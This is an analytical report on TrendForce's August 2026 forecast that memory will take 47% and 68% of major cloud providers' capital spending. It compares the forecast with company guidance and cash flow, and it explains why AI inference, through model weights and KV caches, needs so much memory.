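# TrendForce's August 2026 forecast of cloud capital spending and memory's share of it

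## What did TrendForce forecast in August 2026?

On 25 August 2026 TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that follows the memory chip trade, forecast that capital spending by the world's major cloud providers would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Cloud providers are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centres, both to rent out computing and for their own services. Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on things it will use for years. TrendForce also estimated that two kinds of memory chip, DRAM (which holds the data a processor is working on) and NAND flash (which stores data for later), would together account for 47% of the providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

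Those figures would leave a little under a third of the 2027 budget for everything else in a data centre, including processors, cables and the building.

The figures come from a press release, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), which does not name the cloud providers. Three weeks earlier, TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) gave the firm's usual list of nine: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The first five, all North American, account for nearly 90% of the group's spending in 2026. The August forecast almost certainly covers the same nine, because the dollar amounts match.

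### Where the memory sits in a data centre

Capital spending on a new data centre includes the building, transformers, backup generators, cooling-water pipes, and servers, along with the tall cabinets, or racks, that hold them. It excludes running costs such as electricity and technicians' wages. Memory is in three places in the servers.

An ordinary server has a main processor (the CPU) on a circuit board, with rows of narrow slots on either side. The slots hold memory modules called RDIMMs, the usual form of server DRAM. Each module is about 13 centimetres long and carries a line of DRAM chips. DRAM is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off, so it is used as working space rather than long-term storage.

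An AI server also contains chips built for the heavy arithmetic of AI models, most of them graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. These chips have their own DRAM, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers stack bare DRAM chips, called dies, and the stack goes into the same package as the AI chip rather than into a slot, close enough for data to pass between them very quickly. Stacks of eight and twelve dies are in use or planned. Lee (2026), in *2027년 추정치 상향 구간 진입*, a note for the Korean brokerage DS Investment & Securities, gives the example of 96 dies, which make eight stacks of twelve or twelve stacks of eight. Cloud providers do not normally buy HBM themselves. Nvidia or another chip designer buys it and includes it in the price the provider pays for the finished AI chip.

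NAND flash is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents without power. Data centres use it in enterprise SSDs, storage drives that slide into bays at the front of a server or fill machines used mainly for storage. These drives hold training data, saved copies of AI models and customers' files.

Analysts measure memory output in bits because chips vary too much in capacity for a count of them to be useful. Bit supply is the total capacity that makers produce. It can rise 27% without the number of chips or the makers' revenue rising by the same amount. What buyers spend depends on both the number of bits and the price per bit, so 27% more bits at double the price would cost them about two and a half times as much.

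The August forecast is for higher contract prices, which are the prices that matter for the nine cloud providers. These providers need very large numbers of RDIMMs and SSDs to fill new halls with servers, and buyers this large negotiate directly with the memory makers, usually once a quarter. Traders and smaller manufacturers pay the spot price for smaller lots from day to day, for example when a PC maker runs short. The spot price moves faster and gets more attention in the news.

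### The figures

| | Second half of 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capital spending | – | +98% | +50% |
| Memory's share of that spending | – | 47% | 68% |
| Server DRAM contract prices | +64% | about +270% | no figure |
| Enterprise SSD prices | about +35% | +235% | no figure |
| HBM contract prices | – | – | possibly +70–140% |
| HBM and RDIMMs as a share of DRAM bit supply | – | 51% | – |
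| Bit supply of server DRAM and HBM combined | – | – | +27% |

Because the price rises compound, a server memory module that cost $1,000 in mid-2025 would cost $1,640 at the end of that year and roughly $6,000 at the end of 2026. By the same calculation, enterprise SSDs would reach about four and a half times their mid-2025 price.

Much of the forecast rise in server DRAM prices had already happened when TrendForce published. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) includes the quarterly figures behind the forecast, which TrendForce issued with its release. Contract prices of DDR5, the current generation of server DRAM, rose 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53–58% in the second. TrendForce estimated a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter and forecast 3–8% for the fourth. Compounding the midpoints gives TrendForce's annual figure of 270%, so that figure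 must cover the period from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026. By the end of June, prices were already about three times their late-2025 level, and TrendForce was predicting a sharp slowdown for the rest of the year.

In the quarterly figures that Evertiq reproduced, the price of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, did not change between the first quarter and the fourth. The price of low-power DRAM, which some AI servers use beside the main processor instead of RDIMMs, rose 80–85% in the second quarter alone. HBM prices were due to rise in 2027, under contracts that buyers and makers had been negotiating since the second quarter of 2026. Lee expected those contracts to become more definite in September and October.

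TrendForce attributed the rise in memory's share from 47% to 68% to higher contract prices, especially for HBM, and to larger bit supply. The top of its forecast range for HBM prices is about 40% above the bottom. Uncertainty that large should carry over into memory's share, but TrendForce published the 68% as a single number.

TrendForce expected contract prices for other memory to stay broadly high in 2027 but gave no figure. Since the second quarter of 2026, buyers had signed long-term supply agreements that run beyond the usual quarterly negotiation. Some of these agreements cap the price, which could limit further rises.

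The last two rows of the table are about quantity. HBM and RDIMMs make up 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026, leaving the rest for phones, PCs, cars and other products. The 51% includes RDIMMs in servers bought by banks, universities and many other organisations, so it is not the cloud providers' own share. The 27% growth in 2027 comes from memory makers moving to finer manufacturing processes, which get more bits out of each silicon wafer, and from some new factories raising their output in the second half of the year.

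TrendForce described two ways cloud providers might respond to expensive memory. Higher memory prices give Nvidia and other suppliers a reason to charge more, so providers that still want the same number of AI chips may have to raise their capital spending again. Providers could instead use less memory by fitting smaller RDIMMs, ordering AI chips with less HBM, or trying chips that have an AI model wired permanently into the silicon. Lee interprets Nvidia's attempt to move its planned Rubin Ultra chip from twelve-die to eight-die stacks as a step towards using less memory. Raising capital spending again would push the total above TrendForce's forecast, while using less memory would bring memory's share below it.

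### The forecast in dollars

The text of the release contains growth rates but no dollar totals. The Chinese version, which 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體吃掉AI資本支出！2027年占比達68%* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, doesn't contain any either. But the totals can be calculated from figures that TrendForce gave before and after the release.

On 3 August, TrendForce expected the nine cloud providers to spend more than $886.7 billion in 2026, about 90% more than in 2025. In October it raised the 2026 figure to $957 billion, or 106% above 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The two forecasts imply 2025 spending of about $467 billion and $465 billion, respectively. Starting from $465 billion, growth of 98% gives about $920 billion for 2026, and another 50% gives about $1.38 trillion for 2027.

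Memory's share then comes to about $430 billion in 2026 and $940 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is slightly more than the nine providers' entire capital spending in 2026. It would also leave them about $440 billion for everything other than memory, down from about $490 billion the year before, which is one reason to doubt the 68%.

Daily News' *TrendForce Predicts Memory Will Consume 68% of Major CSP CapEx by 2027*, a short summary of the release, misprints the totals as $92.2 billion and $138.3 billion. The correct amounts are about $922 billion and $1,383 billion. A total of $92.2 billion would be only a fifth of what the providers spent in 2025, whereas TrendForce forecast that their spending would double. The summary also assigns the 51% share of DRAM supply to 2027 instead of 2026.

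### TrendForce as a source

TrendForce has researched memory since 2000 and still uses the name DRAMeXchange for that work. The firm claims 500,000 subscribers (DRAMeXchange, *Semiconductor Research*) and covers the supply chain from chip factories to servers and data centres.

Memory makers and cloud providers negotiate contract prices in private, so TrendForce has to ask for them, and outsiders cannot check its figures against the contracts. In its *Press Center* (2026), TrendForce calls its source a "memory pricing survey", and a release there on 3 July gave the same 13–18% for DRAM contract prices in the third quarter. TrendForce generally derives its enterprise SSD prices from quarterly negotiations in North America, Japan, Europe and other markets, and publishes them after each round. It publishes server memory module prices monthly.

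TrendForce also sells its survey. The catalogue entry for its *DRAMeXchange Market Intelligence Service* lists a year's subscription to the server data at $28,500 for five users. *AI Reshapes Memory*, a five-page report on the memory market, costs $2,000. Subscribers at the highest level get monthly and quarterly reports and a year's access to past spot and contract prices, according to DRAMeXchange's list of services. Members can also get each manufacturer's wafer input and output, and can book calls and meetings with the analysts.

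These are prices for companies that buy, sell or invest in memory. Lee, whose brokerage note came out a week after the release, belongs to the last group. Lee repeats TrendForce's growth rates and both figures for memory's share, then argues that analysts should raise their 2027 earnings estimates for memory makers and that their share prices will then rise. A number from a free press release can thus reach investors quickly without the underlying data. TrendForce has an incentive to publish striking numbers because the releases advertise its subscriptions. It also has an incentive to get memory prices right, because subscribers who take part in the price negotiations would notice errors. That incentive is much weaker for estimates like memory's share, which subscribers can't check against an invoice.

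TrendForce's forecasts also change a great deal, at least in a market moving this fast, so the August forecast is best read as the firm's view that month. In May 2026, its *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised the estimate of worldwide memory revenue in 2026 by 61%, from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion. It also raised the 2027 figure by about half, to more than $1.28 trillion.

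The most serious gap in the release is that TrendForce did not explain how it arrived at 47% or 68%. The figures depend a good deal on, for instance, whether the HBM inside an Nvidia chip counts as spending on memory or on a processor, and at whose price. TrendForce also did not divide memory's share between DRAM and NAND flash in the text. Less than four weeks earlier, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) had predicted that the two markets would diverge in 2027, with DRAM staying scarce while the supply of NAND flash eased. If so, most of the growth in memory's share would have to come from DRAM.

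## How fast is cloud capital spending growing?

Capital spending by the nine cloud providers is roughly doubling in 2026. TrendForce's latest figure, from October, is 106% growth, to more than $957 billion. A year earlier, the firm expected 24%. Results from the four largest spenders support most of that rise, but probably not all of it. Forecasts for 2027 vary much more, from 29% to 60% growth.

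### How the 2026 forecast grew

TrendForce has published at least seven forecasts for 2026. *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covered eight companies and forecast that 2025 spending would match 2023 and 2024 combined. *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) followed less than four weeks later. EMSNow carries the February release as *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026*, and TrendForce published the May release as *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*.

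| Date of forecast | Companies | 2026 spending | Growth over 2025 | Implied 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | 8 | over $520 billion | +24% | $420 billion |
| 6 November 2025 | 8 | over $600 billion | +40% | $429 billion |
| February 2026 | 8 | over $710 billion | +61% | $441 billion |
| May 2026 | 9 | about $830 billion | +79% | $464 billion |
| 3 August 2026 | 9 | over $886.7 billion | about +90% | $467 billion |
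| 25 August 2026 | probably 9 | about $920 billion | +98% | $465 billion |
| 14 October 2026 | 9 | over $957 billion | +106% | $465 billion |

The 2025 total in the first row comes from TrendForce. The later totals, and the $920 billion for 25 August, were calculated from the growth rates.

TrendForce raised its forecast by $437 billion in a year, partly because it began counting another company. In May it added ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and presented the new total as a revision of the old one, without separating ByteDance's share from changes to the forecast for the original eight companies. The last column allows a rough separation. Implied 2025 spending rose by about $23 billion between February and May, which is presumably close to what ByteDance spent that year. For the original eight, growth of 79% on $441 billion would have given about $790 billion. So of the $120 billion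 that TrendForce added in May, about $80 billion was a revision for those eight and $40 billion was ByteDance. TrendForce may also have corrected its 2025 figures for the original eight, which would change the split. ByteDance had not published detailed plans for 2026, so its part of the total is an estimate.

Without ByteDance, the October total would be about $910 billion, still 75% above the first forecast.

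Most of the revisions came soon after the companies' quarterly results, when executives tell investors how much they plan to spend. In November 2025, TrendForce forecast that Meta would spend $118 billion in 2026. After Meta published its first estimate of $115–135 billion, TrendForce raised its forecast to $124.5 billion. It raised the forecast again when Meta increased its range in the spring. But the revisions of 25 August and 14 October fell between rounds of results, so TrendForce must have based them on something else, most likely what it hears from server makers and parts suppliers.

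### The October revision

In October, TrendForce raised its forecasts for both 2026 and 2027. It now expects spending to grow 60% in 2027, instead of the 50% it forecast earlier, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026), a Chinese report of the release. That would bring 2027 spending to $1.531 trillion, the figure given in 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026). The August forecast implied about $1.38 trillion, so TrendForce added about $150 billion to its 2027 forecast in seven weeks. Roughly a third of the increase comes from the higher 2026 forecast and the rest from the faster growth expected in 2027.

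TrendForce gave three reasons for the faster growth. It expected complete servers to become more expensive. Parts shortages were pushing up suppliers' quotes. Some parts suppliers were also asking customers to pay in advance to guarantee delivery, so the cloud providers would have to spend cash earlier.

The first two reasons are about price and the third is about timing. A provider that pays in 2027 for parts arriving in 2028 moves that spending from the second year to the first. Such payments may not belong in the total, because a company may record a deposit to a supplier as another kind of asset until the goods arrive. TrendForce would then be counting money that the company's own capital spending figure leaves out. TrendForce did not divide the ten percentage points among the three reasons, so the effect of timing could be large or trivial.

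TrendForce slightly raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments in 2026, from nearly 31% to 32.2%, and expected growth of almost 36% in 2027. It put the value of all servers at about $639 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. AI servers would make up nearly $920 billion of the 2027 figure, over 90% more than the year before. Their value would grow much faster than their shipments, so higher prices account for much of the growth. These values also cover servers for buyers outside the nine, such as Tesla and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing.

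### What the companies report

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta account for about three-quarters of TrendForce's 2026 total. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026), an investor and consultant, added up the capital spending in their third-quarter results and got over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. Fitzgerald also tracks the companies' guidance, their published estimates of future spending.

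| | 2026 guidance, early in the year | July | October | Third-quarter spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | about $45 billion |
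| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | over $210 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is what remains of Fitzgerald's total after subtracting the other three.

The largest spenders' guidance for 2026 rose by up to $100 billion in the first half of the year and then stopped rising. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, and Amazon and Alphabet left theirs unchanged. The companies gave no sign that they would spend more in 2026 than they had said in July, even though TrendForce had raised its 2026 total to $957 billion about two weeks earlier.

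These are company-wide totals and include spending that has little to do with the cloud. Amazon's $220 billion covers robots, chips and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the third-quarter total, or about two-thirds. Most of Alphabet's spending is on technical infrastructure. In the third quarter, 65% of that went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. The 65% is less than the 68% of all capital spending that TrendForce expects memory alone to take in 2027.

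#### Leases

A finance lease lets a company use a building or server for most of its useful life without buying it, and accountants treat it much like a purchase on credit. Companies differ in how they count these leases in capital spending. Amazon's guidance is for cash spending. 鲍's Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, put third-quarter spending at $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion includes finance leases. Meta counts repayments on its finance leases as they fall due.

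These differences also affect totals across several companies. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, cites a Chinese brokerage's total of $165.1 billion for the same four companies in the second quarter. Fitzgerald's growth rate implies about $172 billion, and leases could well explain the gap.

Some data centres add little to a company's capital spending while they are being built. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. At most about $8 billion of that could appear in Meta's capital spending, and Fitzgerald was unsure whether even that would. Meta will pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

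#### Financial years

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta report by calendar year. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, Oracle's in May and Alibaba's in March, so anyone adding up calendar-year totals has to adjust those three companies' figures. When spending grows 84% a year, a twelve-month period that starts six months later includes about 36% more spending. This difference in timing may explain why TrendForce's May figure for Microsoft was $190 billion and Fitzgerald's July figure was $175 billion. If Microsoft's spending keeps rising from its third-quarter pace, it could easily reach $190 billion in the financial year to June 2027.

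TrendForce may also have overstated growth. It described Microsoft's $190 billion for 2026 as growth of about 130%, which implies that Microsoft spent about $83 billion in 2025. But Fitzgerald's totals imply that Microsoft spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, and four quarters near that rate would total far more than $83 billion. TrendForce seems to have compared a 2026 figure that includes leases with a 2025 figure that excludes them. If its 2025 total for the nine companies includes the same $83 billion, its growth rate for the whole group is too high. Each $10 billion missing from the 2025 total raises the group's 2026 growth rate by about four percentage points, so if $30 billion is missing, the true rate would be about 93% instead of 106%.

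### Can the other five companies fill the gap?

Four of the nine companies have given guidance totaling $720–740 billion, so Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would have to spend a combined $217–237 billion for the total to reach $957 billion. TrendForce's releases give no 2026 total for any of these five, but they contain enough information to roughly check that range.

TrendForce estimated in early August that the North American companies make up nearly 90% of the total. If that still holds, the four Chinese companies will spend about $100 billion in 2026, and Oracle will account for the remaining $120–140 billion.

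A similar calculation puts Oracle's 2025 spending at about $40 billion. Amazon spent $128 billion that year, and TrendForce's growth rates for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft bring the four companies' total to about $370 billion out of $465 billion. TrendForce expected the Chinese companies' spending to grow by more than 80% in 2026, so they spent perhaps $55 billion in 2025. Oracle would have to triple its spending in one year to fit the forecast. It is expanding quickly, partly to build data centres for OpenAI, and in November 2025 TrendForce expected its spending to grow more than that of the other North American companies. Tripling is possible, but it is a lot to assume about one company.

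TrendForce more likely expects the big four to exceed their guidance. In May, well before Amazon raised its own figure from $200 billion to $220 billion, TrendForce expected it to spend more than $230 billion. The quarterly results make an overshoot plausible. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and guidance implies that Alphabet will spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49–59 billion. Guidance leaves only about $93 billion for Amazon and Microsoft together, which spent about $124 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's leases explain only a few billion dollars of the difference. Unless at least one of the two slows its spending sharply, they will exceed their guidance.

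If Amazon and Microsoft repeat their third-quarter spending, the four companies will spend $750–770 billion, and Oracle would need to spend $90–110 billion for the nine to reach TrendForce's October forecast. If Oracle only doubled its spending, to $80 billion, the nine would spend $930–950 billion. Under the companies' current guidance, they would spend $900–920 billion, about what TrendForce forecast in August. The October forecast is achievable, but at the high end of what the companies' numbers support.

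### Forecasts for 2027

The companies have mostly described 2027 in words. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

TrendForce's 60% is the highest growth forecast compared here. In August the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected growth of 29% in 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026). The article is labelled as AI-generated, so its figures deserve some caution. It gives the analysts' consensus for 2027 as $1.2 trillion, which Morgan Stanley considered conservative, and says that spending could reach $1.4 trillion. If the 29% growth corresponds to the $1.2 trillion, spending in 2026 would be about $930 billion. That is close to TrendForce's total, so the two forecasts would differ almost entirely over 2027. On the same base, $1.4 trillion would mean growth of about 50%, which was TrendForce's forecast in August.

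Fitzgerald thinks the big four alone will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027, 35–39% more than their 2026 guidance. Growth of 60% over that guidance would bring their spending to between $1.15 trillion and $1.18 trillion.

TrendForce's record is a reason to take the higher numbers seriously. Its first forecast for 2026 was far too low, and in November 2025 it raised its growth figure for 2025 from 61% to 65%. Part of the gap with Morgan Stanley comes from timing, since the bank's forecast predates the price rises and prepayments behind the October revision. But forecasts for 2027 could still be too high even though earlier ones for 2026 were too low, and the companies now have much less spare cash than they did a year ago.

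### How the companies pay for it

By Fitzgerald's count, the big four's combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $151 billion a quarter earlier and $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending, which includes spending on data centres.

Free cash flow was negative in the latest quarter for three of the four companies. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) puts Meta's at minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking up on its own AI chips, which it now sells to others.

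Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion over twelve months and that free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, after sales and incentives. That spending had risen by $95 billion in a year, while cash from operations had risen by about $38 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." He expects AWS sales to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and 鲍 puts AWS customers' signed but unused orders at $578 billion. Investors were less sure, and Amazon's shares fell 7% after the results, though disappointing retail sales played a part. Alphabet's shares fell heavily the day after it reported its results.

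The spending TrendForce forecasts for 2027 would strain these finances further. If the big four increased their spending by 60%, they would need about $440 billion more than in 2026, seven times their remaining free cash flow. Higher profits could cover some of that, but the rest would have to come from savings, borrowing, new shares, or partners who own the buildings.

Meta told shareholders in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027. It could then sell stock to raise cash while its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, keeps control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

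The companies have also signed contracts for large future purchases, called purchase commitments, which usually don't count as capital spending until the goods arrive. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. The total of nearly $1.08 trillion is more than five times its 2026 capital spending and almost eight times the total a year earlier. Meta's comparable figure is over $800 billion, and the five American companies' combined figure exceeds $3 trillion, according to 金融界. In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) had put Google's purchase commitments at $811 billion.

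These contracts make a fall in spending in 2027 less likely, because the companies can't easily cancel them. They are weaker evidence for growth of 60%, because they run over several years and include energy, rent and, at Alphabet, equipment that it will sell to customers, none of which normally counts as capital spending. Much of the hardware will also need replacing long before the buildings do. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, and its data centres between seven and forty.

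## Why do AI data centres need so much memory?

Memory takes a large part of this spending partly because prices have risen, and partly because running a language model for many people at once requires a lot of it. An AI system has to hold in memory the model itself and, for every conversation in progress, a store of intermediate results that grows with each word. For one long conversation, that store can reach tens of gigabytes. AI agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps, make the conversations longer.

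### What one request puts into memory

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which its developer sets during training. To produce an answer, an AI chip converts the user's text to numbers and passes them through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. The weights have to be in memory before a request arrives, and they stay there between requests. They take up memory equal to the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one.

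MiniMax-M2.7, a 2026 model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and inspect its design. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the original M2's size as 229.9 billion parameters, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same design for M2.7. Most of the parameters take one byte each, according to the configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The model therefore takes up about 230 gigabytes (GB). One of Nvidia's current Rubin GPUs has 288 GB of HBM, so the model fits on one chip with about 58 GB to spare.

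The request arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip first processes all of them together, in a phase called prefill. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. In a step called attention, the layer uses the keys to calculate which earlier tokens matter to the current one, then takes information from those tokens' values.

The chip then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Generating each token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These don't change, so the system stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

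With standard attention, the size of the cache is:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value**

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A layer uses earlier tokens in several parallel calculations, and each set of keys and values stored for these is called a key-value head. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. M2.7 has 62 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At the usual two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes per token, about a quarter of a megabyte.

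| Length of conversation | Cache for one | Cache for a thousand at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 2.5 GB | 2.5 TB |
| 100,000 tokens | 25.4 GB | 25.4 TB |
| 196,608 tokens (M2.7's limit) | 49.9 GB | 49.9 TB |

A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 English words, the length of a novel. An agent working on a large program can process that many in one task.

A thousand users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache. If each cache held 100,000 tokens, the weights would take up less than 1% of the total memory used. Users can share a cache only for text that their requests have in common, such as an operator's standing instructions to the model. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), older software wasted 60–80% of the cache memory because it reserved space for the longest possible answer. Current software allocates space in small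 blocks and wastes less than 4%.

### How far can the cache shrink?

Model designers can shrink the cache by reducing any of the numbers in the formula. M2.7 has 48 attention heads per layer, but they share 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is a sixth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. Meta's Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters needed 0.82 megabytes per token, by Singh's calculation, while a Llama 3 model more than five times as large needs 0.33.

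The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone much further. The design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. For a conversation of a million tokens, its cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads, the number M2.7 has. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which many layers share one cache and each value takes half a byte. The model needs 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A thousand conversations of 100,000 tokens would then need about 89 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent tokens. That is less memory than the weights of most large models take up.

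If every developer did the same, the case for ever more memory would be much weaker. But MiniMax decided against it for M2 after trying versions in which some layers looked back only at recent tokens to save memory. Scores on short texts changed little, but on one test with 128,000 tokens of text the score fell from 90 to 72. An earlier MiniMax model with a less demanding form of attention had also done well on standard tests, but at larger scale it turned out to be worse at reasoning in several steps.

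DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than its predecessor despite the smaller cache. But it also has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the compression hurt performance.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the configurations of their main models, so outsiders can't tell whether they need 250,000 bytes of cache per token or closer to 890. This makes any estimate of memory demand from first principles very uncertain. Smaller caches may also encourage developers to offer longer conversations. Both DeepSeek models accept up to a million tokens, five times M2.7's limit.

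### Why speed matters as well as capacity

To generate one token, which is a word or part of a word, the chip has to read the weights used for that token and the conversation's entire cache. M2.7 uses 9.8 billion of its parameters for each token. With 100,000 tokens in the cache, the chip reads about 9.8 GB of weights and 25.4 GB of cache per token, or about 35 GB in total.

The chip does very little arithmetic on this data. For a single user and weights of two bytes each, Singh calculates about one operation per byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it uses well under 1% of its computing power and spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. During prefill, the chip does more arithmetic per byte because it can use each weight for many tokens at once.

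*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate speeds for different kinds of memory. The last column applies them to M2.7's 35 GB.

| | Capacity | Reading speed | Time to read 35 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.02 seconds |
| One DDR5 server module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.7 seconds |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 9 seconds |

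The HBM4 stack is faster than the server module mainly because it has 2,048 data connections, while the module has 64. So many connections are practical only over a very short distance, which is why the stacks sit in the same package as the AI chip. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks and can read 19.2 terabytes (TB) a second from them. A server can also read from many modules at once, but it is still much slower. Nvidia's newest main processor, Vera, reads its own memory at 1.2 TB a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

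Operators generate tokens for many users at the same time so that the chip can read the model's weights once for the whole group. It still has to read each user's cache separately, so grouping helps much less when conversations are long.

Read speed therefore limits how much HBM is worth having. Nvidia's current rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of HBM and can read all of it about 68 times a second. If active conversations filled that memory, no user could get more than about 68 tokens a second from a model that generates one token at a time. The previous rack had almost as much HBM but could read it only 29 times a second. Some models, including M2.7, raise this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses in one pass.

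Memory built into the processor chip is faster still. Reading DRAM takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as reading on-chip memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But on-chip memory holds very little. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip, which relies on it, has room for about 500 megabytes, so M2.7's weights alone would need some 460 chips. Cerebras and Groq both tried to do without DRAM and had to add it later, according to Ma and Patterson.

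### Where the cache goes when HBM is full

When a user stops to read an answer, 25 GB of cache may stay in memory. The operator can delete it and repeat the prefill when the user returns, or move it to cheaper memory. In a post introducing a new storage system, Nvidia describes four tiers of memory.

| Tier | Access time | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | nanoseconds | caches in use |
| Server DRAM | 10–100 nanoseconds | caches waiting to go back to HBM |
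| SSDs in or near the server | microseconds | caches likely to be useful again soon |
| Shared storage | milliseconds | old conversations, logs and results |

In 2025 Nvidia released Dynamo, software that moves caches between these tiers. It sends less-used caches down to server DRAM and SSDs and brings them back when a conversation resumes. Reading M2.7's 25 GB cache from server DRAM at Vera's speed would take about a fiftieth of a second. Reading it from a single flash card would take more than six seconds, so a practical system has to spread the cache over many drives.

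DeepSeek's papers show how a large operator uses the tiers. For V4, DeepSeek gave the cache enough SSD space to keep most conversations for more than 72 hours. Nearly half of that space held data about the most recent tokens, which was useful for only a few minutes. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved that data to a pool of server DRAM that takes up 10% of each machine's memory. Together with the smaller cache, this cut the amount stored on SSDs to about an eighth of what it had been.

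In January 2026 Nvidia announced a fifth tier, now called CMX, between the server's own SSDs and general shared storage. Nvidia describes it as flash storage shared by many GPUs and used only for KV caches. One rack holds about 9,600 TB, according to TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026). That would fit roughly 378,000 M2.7 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, though Nvidia's customers may well use it for models with much smaller caches.

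Flash can't replace HBM for a conversation in progress, because it is slow and wears out with repeated writing, and the cache grows with every new token. Extra flash therefore adds to a data centre's memory without reducing the need for the faster kinds, except where an operator can use it instead of HBM to store idle caches.

### Why agents raise demand

A simple chatbot calls the model once for each question, while an agent calls it many times. The model may start a web search or run a piece of code, and the result is then added to the conversation, which the model uses to choose its next step.

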